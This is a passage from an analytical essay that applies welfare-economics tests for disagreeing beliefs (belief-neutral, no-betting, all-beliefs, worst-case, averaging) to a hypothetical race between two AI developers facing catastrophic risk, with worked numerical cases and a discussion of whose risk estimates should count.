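Each side trusts its own AI more than its rival's, which makes both more eager to accelerate, as the saviour premium does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If its rival is accelerating, a side that joins in raises its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 192 = 57.6. Without the difference in trust, it would be worth 24. If its rival is careful, a side that accelerates expects 0.8 × 122 − 0.2 × 70 = 83.6, which is more than it gets from mutual care, so the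 race is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides put the risk at 16 percent whoever won, accelerating against a careful rival would be worth only 50, and the race would be a coordination game.

The two sides nevertheless agree about the total danger. At even odds of winning, side 1 puts it at

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16 percent,

and side 2 gets the same answer. So does anyone who uses a weighted average of their beliefs. At 16 percent, well above the break-even value, the race is worth 90 − 64 = 26 to each side. It costs the two sides 68 in total compared with mutual care, under every belief the planner considers. Like the drivers who agreed on the number of accidents but not on who would have them, the two sides disagree only about where the danger lies.

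The two sides also need to distrust each other about equally. If side 2 thought the two AIs had risks of 1 and 9 percent, it would put the overall risk at 5 percent. That is below 7.5 percent, so the test would be inconclusive.

Combining this case with Case 2 shows a weakness in the test. Suppose each side is now 90 percent sure that it will win. Each side then puts the total danger at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8 percent, which is below the break-even value. The race is therefore better than mutual care under both beliefs and under every weighted average of them. But the sides' reasons are incompatible, because each thinks the race will be fairly safe on the grounds that it will probably win.

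A planner could take the midpoint on each question separately, giving the sides even odds of winning and each AI a 16 percent risk. The total risk would then be 16 percent, and the race would be worse than mutual care. This belief is not a weighted average of the two sides' beliefs, because such an average makes it likely that the safer side, whichever it is, will also win. In this example, the race therefore passes the basic version of the test because of the kind of spurious unanimity that Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted to avoid. If the planner adds the midpoint belief to the set of reasonable beliefs, as their method allows, the test gives no verdict.

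### When the test adds something new

In Cases 1, 3 and 4, the race was inefficient under the belief-neutral test only when both sides already preferred mutual care by their own estimates. This is because the game is symmetric. When the sides have equal stakes and agree that their odds are even, each side's expected gain or loss from the race is half of the total under its own belief. The race can therefore lower the total under both beliefs only if both sides expect it to leave them worse off. An analyst could have reached the same verdict by asking each side which outcome it preferred.

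The odds have to be even as well as agreed, unless one side can pay the other. Suppose both sides accept that side 1 has an 80 percent chance of winning, that q is 2 percent and that speed brings no other benefit. Side 1 gets 76 from the race and prefers it to an equal split of mutual care, but side 2 gets only 28, so the total is lower than under mutual care. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also notes that when the risk is low, a side that is likely to win can prefer a race to a pause even if its rival doesn't. If the sides split the total from mutual care 84 to 36, both would prefer it to the race.

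Unequal losses have a similar effect. Suppose the benefit is 30, as in Case 3, and both sides put q at 10 percent, but side 1 would lose 100 in a catastrophe and side 2 would lose 700. The race is worth 80 to side 1 and 20 to side 2, for a total of 100. Side 1 wants to race, but mutual care ranks higher under the test because side 2 loses more from the race than side 1 gains. The two sides agree about every probability, so their conflict is about interests, and the planner's verdict depends on weighing one side's losses against the other's.

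The test adds most when each side expects to win. If w is the chance of winning that a side gives itself, and b is again what it gains from speed, it prefers the race when

b + 80(w − 0.5) > 400q.

The middle term is what the side expects to gain at its rival's expense, and it disappears from the total under any common belief. Without it, the race is worthwhile only when b exceeds 400q. So for some range of risk estimates, both sides want a race that is inefficient under both of their beliefs. If each side gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning, that range is 0 to 6 percent when speed brings no benefit, and 7.5 to 13.5 percent when it brings a benefit of 30.

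The benefit matters as much as the overconfidence. With a benefit of 30, the estimates of 2 and 5 percent from Case 2 would both fall below the range, and the test would favor the race. If the sides instead put q at 10 and 12 percent, they would value the race at 74 and 66. Both would choose it over mutual care, even though it would leave them worse off together by 20 on side 1's estimate of the danger and by 36 on side 2's.

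## Do other tests for people who disagree give the same verdict?

Under the belief-neutral test, that last race is inefficient even though both sides want it. Some economists hesitate to overrule people who agree, and their tests can leave such a race unranked or even approve it. Others want a verdict in every case and are willing to choose which belief to use in order to reach one.

### The no-betting test

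The no-betting Pareto test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler has two conditions. Option f dominates option g if

1. everyone whom the change affects prefers f to g by their own beliefs, and
2. there is at least one probability distribution p₀ under which they would all still prefer f to g.

In symbols, the second condition is

Σₛ p₀(s)uᵢ(f(s)) > Σₛ p₀(s)uᵢ(g(s))

for every affected person i. Nobody has to hold the belief p₀.

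In Case 2, each side gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning, speed brings no benefit, and the sides put the catastrophe probability (q) at 2 and 5 percent. They value the race at 76 and 64, and both value mutual care at 60, so the race meets the first condition. The second condition requires a shared belief under which the race is worth more than 60 to each side, and so more than 120 in total. Under any shared belief the total is 120 − 800q, which is never more than 120, so the race fails the second condition and doesn't dominate mutual care.

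Mutual care doesn't dominate the race either. It fails the first condition because neither side prefers it by its own beliefs, and no payment between them could change that. It fails even though many shared beliefs would favor it. At even odds and a q of 3.5 percent, for example, the race is worth only 46 to each side. The no-betting test therefore gives no verdict where the belief-neutral test favors mutual care.

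In Case 3, speed is worth 30 to each side and both expect even odds, so each values the race at 90 − 400q. If their estimates of q are 10 and 30 percent, both sides prefer mutual care and would still do so if they shared either estimate, so mutual care dominates. With estimates of 1 and 5 percent, the race dominates for the same reason. With estimates of 2 and 30 percent, the first side prefers the race and the second prefers mutual care, so the test gives no verdict. The belief-neutral test gives the same results.

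An analyst can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable p₀ exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the parties, there is some state of the world in which their weighted total is higher under f than under g. If even one set of weights has no such state, no suitable p₀ exists. Equal weights show this in Case 2, because the race gives the two sides a total of 120 without a catastrophe and −680 with one. This check could be useful when governments have reasons to hide or exaggerate their estimates.

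The first condition is harder to check in a race than in a market. Two people who swap assets voluntarily show that each prefers the swap, but two countries can race without preferring the race to both being careful. In Case 1, both countries raced even though each would have preferred that both be careful.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler show that the agreements that fail the second condition are exactly the ones that would let a bookmaker profit from the parties' disagreement. Suppose a bookmaker learns only that both sides in Case 2 want the race. The race's only benefit is a better chance of winning, so each side must think it will probably win. The bookmaker can charge each side slightly more than 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that side wins, and make a profit whoever wins.

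### Is silence enough?

Brunnermeier and colleagues object that the no-betting test can't rank the pillow bet. No shared belief justifies the bet, so it doesn't dominate leaving the pillow alone. But both men want to bet, so leaving the pillow alone doesn't dominate the bet. Their own planner assumes that some beliefs are distorted, and so has no reason to defer to the men's wishes.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler make no such assumption and prefer to be cautious. Their test never ranks two options that the own-belief Pareto test leaves unranked, and it withdraws a ranking only if no belief could support it. They think a small change to the Pareto criterion is the right first step because economists accept the criterion so widely.

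This caution suits the use they have in mind. They imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and an investment bank to produce one shared belief under which neither loses from a proposed deal. If the two can't, the regulator can refuse to approve it. An analyst who wants to call a race inefficient needs more than a reason to withhold approval. In Case 2, the no-betting test removes the argument that the race must be good because both sides want it, but it doesn't give an argument for mutual care.

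### A belief that neither side holds

The two tests can also contradict each other. Suppose again that each side gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning and gains 30 from speed, and that they put q at 10 and 12 percent. They value the race at 74 and 66, so both want it. If both believed that the odds were even and q was 1 percent, each would value the race at 86. The race therefore passes the no-betting test, although the belief-neutral test ranks mutual care above it. Both sides reject the belief that justifies the race, since neither puts q below 10 percent.

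Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler deliberately allow such beliefs. In one of their examples, Abigail and Bart can each keep two units of income or put them into a joint project. The project pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and 4 to each in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. Under any average of their beliefs, the project's expected total payoff is 3, less than the 4 they started with. But if the three states were equally likely, each would expect about 2.3, more than the 2 each put in. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue that at least one of the two is certain of something false, so an observer shouldn't rely on their shared conviction that state 3 is impossible.

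The same could be true of two governments that are both sure of winning. If they can be so wrong about their odds of winning, they can also be wrong about the risk of catastrophe. But they could be wrong in either direction, and the true risk might be 30 percent rather than 1 percent. The no-betting test requires only one favorable belief, even if many unfavorable ones are just as plausible.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge a related problem. Suppose an analyst adds a state in which option f brings everyone eternal bliss, and all the parties give that state a probability of zero. If they already wanted f, it will now pass the test, because some hypothetical belief puts enough weight on the new state. In Case 2, adding a future in which the race is worth 1,000 to each side would be enough. Forecasts of extraordinary wealth from AI are easy to find, so the result may depend on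 which futures the analyst includes.

### The all-beliefs test

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes a stricter second condition. Each party must still prefer f to g by their own beliefs, and must also be better off with f according to *every other party's* beliefs. With two parties this takes four comparisons, and with n parties it takes n².

The idea is that people should deal with each other in good faith. Gayer and colleagues imagine Ann asking her father about a bet on the stock market. He tells her that if her beliefs are right, her partner is making a mistake, and she should warn him instead of profiting from it.

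A variation on the deal between Agnes and Barry shows how the all-beliefs test differs from the no-betting test. The terms are the same, and so are the estimates of success, with Ada's at 90 percent and Babbage's at 30, but Ada will also have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Babbage still expects to gain, but he would advise his own daughter not to take Ada's side. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would want it at 90 percent, but it fails the all-beliefs test because, at Babbage's 30 percent, Ada's side isn't worth taking.

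In Case 2, each side expects its rival to be worse off in the race than under mutual care, so the race fails the all-beliefs test. Mutual care also fails because neither side wants it, so the test gives no verdict. In Case 3, the two sides get equal payoffs under any belief, so the all-beliefs test gives the same results as the no-betting test.

The stricter condition matters for the confident rivals who put q at 10 and 12 percent. Their race doesn't pass the all-beliefs test because, under side 1's belief, side 2 would get only 26. The troubling example at the end of Case 4, in which each side trusted only its own AI and was 90 percent sure of winning, doesn't pass either. That race raised the total under both beliefs, but under each side's belief the other side would get about 39, compared with 60 from mutual care.

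The all-beliefs test is also transitive, meaning that if h passes against f and f passes against g, then h passes against g. Gayer and colleagues prove that the no-betting test is not transitive, using numbers that could describe two rivals escalating a race, each certain that it will win.

| | If side 1 wins | If side 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Partial race | Side 1 gets 2, side 2 gets −3 | Side 1 gets −1, side 2 gets 2 |
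| Full race | Side 1 gets 4, side 2 gets −4 | Side 1 gets −4, side 2 gets 4 |

Both sides want to move from no race to a partial race, and from a partial race to a full one. If both believed side 1 had a 35 percent chance of winning, both would prefer the partial race to no race. If both believed the chance was 65 percent, both would prefer the full race to the partial one. Each step therefore passes the no-betting test. But no shared belief could make both sides prefer the full race to no race, so an analyst who approved each step separately would have approved a pure bet.

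Even so, Gayer and colleagues recommend the no-betting test to regulators, because it blocks fewer trades and a regulator can apply it without knowing the traders' beliefs.

### Looking at the worst case

In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) see no particularly compelling way to measure welfare when beliefs differ. They argue that a test that demands an improvement under many possible beliefs will rank very few options, and that a test that can use a different belief for each comparison will tend to be intransitive.

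They have tried more than one approach themselves. In a 2013 version of their work, as Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe it, a planner values each option by the expected utility of the worst-off person under the least favorable belief in a set. In a simple form, the value of option f is the minimum of

Eₚ[uᵢ(f)]

over every person i and every belief p in the set, and the planner chooses the option with the highest minimum.

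Suppose the set contains the two sides' beliefs. In Case 2, the lowest value in the race is the 16 that side 1 gets under side 2's belief, so the planner chooses mutual care, which gives 60. In Case 3, if the estimates are 10 and 30 percent or 2 and 30 percent, the lowest value in the race is −30 and the planner chooses mutual care. If they are 1 and 5 percent, the lowest value is 70 and the planner chooses the race.

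This approach gives a verdict where the other tests give none, but only by adopting the pessimist's estimate. If side 1 lowered its estimate from 2 percent to nearly zero, the result would be the same. A side that wanted the race to end would also have a reason to overstate its fears.

The approach favors mutual care only if mutual care has a good worst case. Suppose the set also includes a belief under which slowing down has a 25 percent chance of letting a reckless third party cause the catastrophe. Under that belief, mutual care is worth 60 − 100 = −40 to each side. If the race is worth at least −30 under the same belief, the planner chooses it.

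In the 2015 version, Blume and colleagues instead work out which true probabilities would make a policy an improvement, whether for everyone, for the worst-off person, or in a weighted total. In one example, two people share a fixed amount and bet on which of two states will occur, each giving a different state a 60 percent chance. Undoing the bet would make both better off only if the true probability of either state were between about 45 and 55 percent.

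In Case 2, if q is 3.5 percent, mutual care is better for both sides only when side 1's chance of winning is between 32.5 and 67.5 percent. But it improves the total, and the position of whichever side is worse off, whatever that chance is.

Blume and colleagues suggest that there is a strong initial case for a policy if it is an improvement under a large set of possible probabilities. In Case 3, mutual care is better for every q from 7.5 to 100 percent, which is more than nine-tenths of the scale. The size of that range would be persuasive only if every part of the scale were equally plausible. Someone who puts the danger at 2 percent thinks most of the range is irrelevant.

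### Averaging the estimates

A planner can also average the parties' beliefs, as in the theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. Their planner must follow unanimous judgments only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In Case 2, the sides disagree about the odds in the race, so the planner may reject it even though both want it. Any weighted average of their beliefs puts q between 2 and 5 percent, so mutual care is better whatever the weights.

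The weights also make no difference in Case 3 if both estimates are on the same side of the break-even probability (q*) of 7.5 percent. They do matter if the estimates are 2 and 30 percent. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 16 percent, and the race is worth only 52 in total, compared with 120 for mutual care. If the optimist's weight is w, the planner uses

2w + 30(1 − w) percent,

which falls below 7.5 once w passes about 80 percent. A planner who trusted the optimist that much more than the pessimist would approve the race.

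A planner could use a geometric mean instead. This means taking the square root of the product of the two chances of catastrophe, doing the same for the two chances of no catastrophe, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

√(0.02 × 0.30) / [√(0.02 × 0.30) + √(0.98 × 0.70)] ≈ 8.6 percent.

The race is then worth about 112 in total, so mutual care is only slightly better. The geometric mean favors the race once the optimist's weight passes about 55 percent. At a weight of 75 percent, the geometric mean is about 4 percent and favors the race, while the arithmetic mean is 9 percent and favors mutual care.

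A planner who accepts the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler has to use the arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean has an advantage when new evidence arrives, because it gives the same result whether the planner averages the estimates before or after updating them. Suppose everyone sees a warning sign that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The two estimates rise from 2 to 3.9 percent and from 30 to 46.2 percent, so their arithmetic mean becomes 25 percent. A planner who averaged the original estimates first would get 16 percent, then raise it to 27.6 percent. The geometric mean is 15.8 percent either way.

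Neither mean can use evidence that the sides keep from each other. *Bayesian social aggregation* adds that, in its model, a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted Pareto condition already knows enough to pool their private information.

In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) derives equal weights from six conditions. Anonymity, the condition that fixes the weights, requires the planner to treat everyone alike. Equal weights therefore follow from an idea of fairness and don't imply that both people are equally likely to be right.

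Brandl's planner also takes the unusual step of rescaling each person's utility before adding, so that their worst possible outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1. This can reverse a verdict even when the sides agree about the danger. In the earlier example, speed is worth 30, both sides put q at 10 percent, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for side 1 and 700 for side 2. The race leaves side 1 better off by 20 and side 2 worse off by 40, so mutual care has the higher total. But side 1's possible payoffs run from −50 to 130, while side 2's run from −650 to 130. Side 1 therefore gains about 11 percent of its range and side 2 loses about 5 percent of its own, so after rescaling the race has the higher total. A planner who thinks that a larger loss should count for more would reject this method.

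### A planner who doubts every model

Mudekereza's planner, who worries that everyone's model is somewhat wrong, values option f at

minₚ {Eₚ[u(f)] + λ min_q R(p‖q)},

where u is the total utility, q is any of the beliefs that the planner finds plausible, and R(p‖q) measures how far p is from q. In effect, an imaginary opponent picks the probability p that makes f look worst, but has to pay a penalty for moving away from the plausible beliefs. A smaller λ makes the penalty smaller, so it represents a more worried planner.

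Suppose the estimates in Case 3 are 1 and 5 percent and λ is 400. The opponent starts from 5 percent and raises the probability of catastrophe to 28 percent. At that probability, the race is worth −44 in total. The penalty adds back 113, so the planner values the race at 69 and chooses mutual care, which is worth 120. This race passes every other test so far. The planner would approve it too if λ were above about 980, but the two sides' beliefs don't determine how worried the planner should be.

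That calculation uses the whole range of beliefs between the two estimates. Mudekereza proves that dropping the averages and using only the parties' own beliefs would not change the value the planner gives any option.

Under Mudekereza's rule, a planner who is free to choose which beliefs to use picks those under which the best policy yields the highest welfare, and so ends up with one person's belief. It seems strange for a planner who fears being wrong to choose the belief that makes the future look best. For the two options in Case 3, with estimates of 2 and 30 percent and λ still at 400, the planner adopts the optimist's belief. The race is worth 132 under that belief, while the best option under the pessimist's, mutual care, is worth 120. The planner therefore approves the race. If the planner used the whole range of beliefs instead, the race would be valued at −248 and rejected.

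Averaging becomes possible again if each party finds a range of probabilities plausible and the ranges overlap. In one of Mudekereza's results, the ranges are equally wide, as measured by R, and just wide enough to share a single point. That point is a weighted average of the parties' central estimates. For central estimates of 2 and 30 percent, it is about 14 percent, which again favors mutual care.

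### When both sides reserve judgment

These tests all treat differences in belief as the source of misleading agreement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that people can reach such an agreement even when they share the same set of beliefs.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. Without it, both get 0. With it, Ann gets 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and Bob gets the reverse. Both put the probability of the state that favors Ann anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, and each judges one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every probability in that range.

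Ann won't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at 80 percent she would expect to gain 10 from the reform. Bob won't say it either, because he would expect to gain 10 at 20 percent. A planner need not respect this shared reluctance, because Ann and Bob have opposite reasons for it and the reform lowers their total utility by 40 in both states.

Two rivals could be in the same position. Suppose that speed brings no benefit, and that both rivals put q at 2 percent and side 1's chance of winning somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. Neither will say that mutual care is at least as good as the race, since each could get 76 from the race if the odds were in its favor. But the race is worth 104 in total at any odds and mutual care is worth 120, so a belief-neutral planner who checked every probability in the shared range would still favor mutual care.

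Kurata and Nakamura prove that a planner who always follows this kind of agreement can't give weight to everyone's tastes unless everyone holds the same exact probability. They therefore ask the planner to follow it only when people have the same tastes about the possible results. For every combination of people's plausible beliefs, the planner must then keep at least one weighted average of them.

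Kurata and Nakamura's rule limits how selective the planner can be. Suppose that in Case 3 side 1 finds any q from 2 to 9 percent plausible and side 2 any q from 20 to 30 percent. Neither side will say that the race is at least as good as mutual care, but a planner who used only side 1's figure of 2 percent would. The rule requires the planner to also keep some probability between 9 and 20 percent, and the race is worse than mutual care at every probability in that range.

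### Where the verdicts differ

In Case 1, where speed brought no benefit and both sides preferred mutual care, all these tests favor mutual care. The table compares their verdicts in the other cases. The worst-case and robust planners consider the two sides' beliefs and every belief in between, with λ = 400 for the robust planner.

| Test | Case 2: both expect to win (q of 2% and 5%) | Case 3: 10% and 30% | Case 3: 1% and 5% | Case 3: 2% and 30% | Both expect to win, with benefits (10% and 12%) |
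|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-belief Pareto | Race | Care | Race | Silent | Race |
| Belief-neutral, comparing totals | Care | Care | Race | Silent | Care |
| No-betting | Silent | Care | Race | Silent | Race |
| All-beliefs | Silent | Care | Race | Silent | Silent |
| Worst case | Care | Care | Race | Care | Care |
| Equal-weight average | Care | Care | Race | Care | Care |
| Robust planner | Care | Care | Care | Care | Care |

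The verdicts in the first column depend on what a planner owes to people who agree. Only the own-belief test counts the gains that each side expects at the other's expense. The no-betting and all-beliefs tests disregard the agreement to race, but neither test counts mutual care as better while the people involved still want something else. Under the remaining tests, the planner judges what is good for both sides without either side's consent, and most of these tests also let one side's gain make up for the other's loss.

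The tests differ in how they treat a disagreement that nobody can settle, here between estimates of 2 and 30 percent. The worst-case planner lets the pessimist's estimate decide the verdict, because a catastrophe would be much worse than a delay. Equal averaging gives both estimates the same weight, which is fair to the two sides but may not reflect how much each one knows. A planner who gives no verdict accepts that the answer depends on which side is right and declines to guess.

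The no-betting test and the robust planner both allow that the two sides may be wrong about something they agree on, but they use this doubt in opposite ways. When the sides put the risk of catastrophe at 10 and 12 percent, the race passes the no-betting test because the risk might be lower than both think. When they put it at 1 and 5 percent, the robust planner rejects the race because the risk might be higher. The no-betting test puts the burden of proof on anyone who objects to what the parties want, while the robust planner puts it on anyone who wants to take the risk.

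## Whose beliefs should count?

Only Joe and Bob can gain or lose from their pillow bet, so a planner can judge it by considering the two of them. An AI catastrophe would also harm billions of people who never chose to race. An analyst who wants to include them has to decide whose gains and losses to add to the total and whose probabilities to count in the set of reasonable beliefs.

The people whose beliefs count need not be the people whose welfare counts. An infant could die in a catastrophe but has no opinion about its probability. A pillow maker with no money on Joe and Bob's bet about a pillow's filling might know more about the filling than either man. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call choosing a social welfare function an ethical problem and choosing collective beliefs an epistemic problem, or a problem about knowledge.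 They see no reason why one theorem should solve both.

### Counting everyone's losses

In Case 3, speed is worth 30 to each side and a catastrophe would cost each side 400, which gives a break-even probability (q*) of 7.5 percent. Suppose that the rest of the world would also gain 30 from speed, but would lose 1,600 in a catastrophe. The total gain is now 90 and the total loss is 2,400, so

q* = 90/2,400 = 3.75 percent.

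The table shows how much the race adds to the total, compared with mutual care, under each side's estimate of the catastrophe probability (q).

| The two sides' estimates | Counting only the two sides | Result | Counting everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 6% | +28 and +12 | The race is better | −6 and −54 | Mutual care is better |
| 5% and 30% | +20 and −180 | Silent | −30 and −630 | Mutual care is better |
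| 1% and 5% | +52 and +20 | The race is better | +66 and −30 | Silent |
| 2% and 30% | +44 and −180 | Silent | +42 and −630 | Silent |

The estimates of the danger stay the same in every row. In the first row, the verdict under the belief-neutral test changes from efficient to inefficient. In the second, the disagreement no longer prevents a verdict, because both estimates are above the new break-even value.

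The break-even value falls because the outsiders in this example have little to gain and a lot to lose. If they gained 120 from speed, q* would still be 7.5 percent. If they gained 240, perhaps because most of the people whom new medicines would save live outside the racing countries, q* would rise to 12.5 percent. An analyst who counts the outsiders' possible deaths but not the benefits they would get from new medicines will make the race look worse than it is.

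Outsiders also matter to the tests that require agreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler count people as involved in a choice if it affects them in at least one state of the world, however unlikely they think that state is. The choice to race therefore involves everyone an AI catastrophe would kill. The outsiders here prefer mutual care if they put q above 30/1,600, or about 1.9 percent. In that case, the race can't pass the own-belief, no-betting or all-beliefs test, even if both racers want it.

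In principle, the outsiders could pay the racers to slow down. With estimates of 4 and 6 percent, a payment of 31, split equally between the two sides, would leave everyone better off than the race under both beliefs, so the race is also inefficient by the Pareto version of the belief-neutral test. But billions of people have no obvious way to raise and deliver the money, and they might reasonably object to paying someone not to endanger them. If no payment is possible, the Pareto version is inconclusive, because mutual care would leave the racers worse off.

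### Judging harm by the actor's belief

So far, the set includes only the racers' beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues offer one argument for leaving out the outsiders' beliefs. They start from the libertarian view that people should be free to make any choice that doesn't harm others. They argue that when people disagree about the harm, the belief of the person causing it is the one that matters, not the belief of the person exposed to it.

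Judging an action by the actor's belief protects people from other people's unfounded fears. Suppose a woman wants to install a wireless router, and her neighbor is convinced that the signal will kill him. If his belief settled the matter, he could forbid the router, and someone else could forbid almost anything. Using the actor's belief also produces a criticism that the actor can't dismiss as another person's mistake. A planner can tell Joe that, by his own estimate, he gains less from the pillow bet than Bob loses, without telling him he is wrong about the pillow.

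In the pillow bet, each man both causes harm and suffers it, so the planner considers both beliefs anyway. In an AI race, most of the people exposed to the danger aren't causing it. If both racers put q at 1 percent, they expect the race to benefit these outsiders by 30 − 16 = 14. An outsider who puts q at 10 percent expects the same group to lose 130.

If only the racers' belief counts, the more confident of safety they are, the less harm they appear to do. They also have less reason to run a safety test that might raise their estimate of the risk. The most confident actor, who may just be the most careless, then decides how much risk strangers bear. The belief-neutral test avoids this if its set of beliefs includes those of outsiders. When the set contains beliefs of 1 and 10 percent, the race adds 66 to everyone's total at 1 percent but subtracts 150 at 10 percent, so it no longer passes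 the test.

Philosophers who write about risk have tried to protect both the people who act and the people they endanger. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that people have a right not to be exposed to relevant harm by others without sufficient reason, but that everyone also has a limited right to act in ways that put others at risk. Generally permitting some risks would leave people's well-being unprotected, while generally banning others would take away too much freedom. A race that might kill everyone seems to need a sufficient reason. The racers could cite the prospect of new medicines, but whether that is sufficient again depends on the probability of catastrophe.

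Other accounts also need to say what the relevant risk is. *Risky Killing* (2017) argues that risks count against an action objectively, and then has to explain which kind of probability it means. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) tries to solve puzzles about that right by distinguishing risk based on probability from risk based on what would normally happen. But rivals can also disagree about what is normal for a technology that nobody has built. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that "risk" sometimes means that a decision is made with known probabilities, and an AI race is not a risk in that sense.

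Courts can judge a risky act by the standard of a prudent person rather than by the beliefs of the actor or the victim. In the English case of Vaughan v Menlove (1837), Menlove had stacked hay near his neighbor's cottages and ignored warnings that it could catch fire. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment, but the court asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. By this standard, a racer that ignored evidence of danger could not use its confidence as an excuse. The standard is less helpful when prudent people have seen the same evidence and still disagree.

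In that situation, a racer could distinguish the belief it argues for from the belief it acts on. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, says people have two aims in forming beliefs. One is to believe what is most probably true given all their evidence, including what other informed people think. The other is to rely only on objective evidence and arguments, even if this makes them less likely to be right. A company could therefore keep arguing that the risk is 1 percent, which might improve the debate, but use a higher figure when its decision endangers strangers.

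### How one person can silence the test

The drawback of including more people's beliefs is that the belief-neutral test may no longer reach a verdict. The test favors mutual care only if the lowest estimate is above q*, and it favors the race only if the highest is below q*. Adding a person can widen the range of estimates but can't narrow it, so if q* stays the same, an inconclusive test will remain inconclusive.

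Outsiders who fear a catastrophe can stop the planner from approving a race, but they can't make the planner condemn it if even one racer's estimate of the risk is below the break-even value, q*. Counting the outsiders' losses, and not just their beliefs, changes q* and can produce a verdict where there was none.

A large population will almost always include someone with an extreme view. Suppose 99 percent of people put the danger above q*. If a planner chooses 100 people at random, the chance that all 100 put it above q* is about 37 percent. With 500 people, the chance is less than 1 percent. A test that included everyone on Earth would give a verdict only when nearly any probability led to the same verdict, as with the pillow.

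People could also misreport their beliefs to influence the result. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies a game in which people choose what beliefs to report and a rule averages the reports. It finds that the equilibrium average matches the prices in a parimutuel betting pool, the kind that racetracks use. Suppose one side believes the risk is 2 percent, the other believes it is 30 percent, and each wants the average to be as close as possible to its own estimate. Honest reports would average 16 percent. In equilibrium, the optimist reports zero and the pessimist reports 60 percent, so the average is 30 percent, as the pessimist wants.

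A false report can distort the belief-neutral test even more. With estimates of 5 and 30 percent, the test favors mutual care once it counts everyone's losses. The side that estimates 5 percent expects to gain 10 from the race, so it would like to avoid that result, and it could do so by claiming that its estimate is 3 percent.

### Whom can the planner leave out?

A planner can leave out beliefs known to be wrong, but has to identify them without knowing the true risk. Suppose three people put q at 1, 5 and 30 percent, and q* is 3.75 percent. The verdict favors mutual care if the planner leaves out the first person, and the race if the planner leaves out the other two. A planner with a choice like this should set the exclusion rules before looking at the verdicts.

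One option is to count only the beliefs of experts. This would exclude many people who have never thought about the question, but it is hard to say who the experts are. Someone who knows how to build an AI system may know little about how governments would respond to an accident. People also choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. A researcher who thinks AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it, and one who thinks the danger is small may never take up safety research. A panel drawn only from AI developers or only from safety researchers could therefore be badly unrepresentative.

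A track record is better evidence than a job title. A planner could check how well people had forecast technical progress, accidents or new laws. But someone can be good at predicting next year's events and bad at judging an unprecedented disaster, and the planner would learn little from the race itself unless it ended in catastrophe. Suppose the planner trusts two forecasters equally, one who puts the risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at 10. If the race ends safely, an outcome the first gave a 99 percent chance and the second a 90 percent chance, the planner should be only about 52 percent confident that the first was right rather than the second.

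The planner might also discount beliefs that people have a motive to hold. A company that hopes to make billions from a race has a motive to believe that racing is safe, and an organization that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has a motive to believe that racing is dangerous. Either could be right. The planner would have a stronger reason to discount someone's estimate if it dropped when they joined an AI company, without any new evidence, or if they were an executive who gave one figure in private and another in public. Even then, the planner could use the earlier or private figure instead of ignoring the person.

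Confidence is a poor guide to whose beliefs should count. The planner in Mudekereza's model gives more weight to people who consider a narrower range of probabilities plausible. In one version, the planner can use only a probability that lies in everyone's range. Suppose an optimist's central estimate of the risk is 2 percent, with a range that goes up to 5 percent, and a pessimist's is 30 percent, with a range that goes down to 5 percent. The planner has to use 5 percent, the only probability in both ranges, which amounts to giving the optimist's central estimate about 89 percent of the weight. That makes sense if the optimist's range is narrow because of better evidence, but an overconfident optimist with the same range would get just as much weight.

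### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

Removing bad estimates does not help if the truth lies outside the range of those that remain. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler compare each person's belief to a statistical estimate of an unknown quantity. A statistician with two estimates wouldn't assume that the true value lies between them.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler illustrate this with Amy and Bruce, who assign chances to three possible events. Amy gives them 40, 30 and 30 percent, and Bruce gives them 30, 32.5 and 37.5 percent. Both think the third event is at least as likely as the second, so it is also at least as likely under every average of their beliefs. But fairly small errors could have put the two events in the wrong order. Gilboa and his coauthors see no good reason to rule out chances of 32.5, 37.5 and 30 percent.

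Racers could easily share an error about the danger, because they are not a random sample of those who studied it. Suppose five companies study equally good evidence and put the risk at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent. If each has the same stakes as a side in Case 3, a company wants to race only if its estimate is below 7.5 percent. The three most optimistic companies race and the other two stay out. A planner who uses only the racers' beliefs will never consider a risk above 5 percent, although the average of all five estimates is 7.6 percent. This is a reason to also count the beliefs of companies that looked at the evidence and decided not to race.

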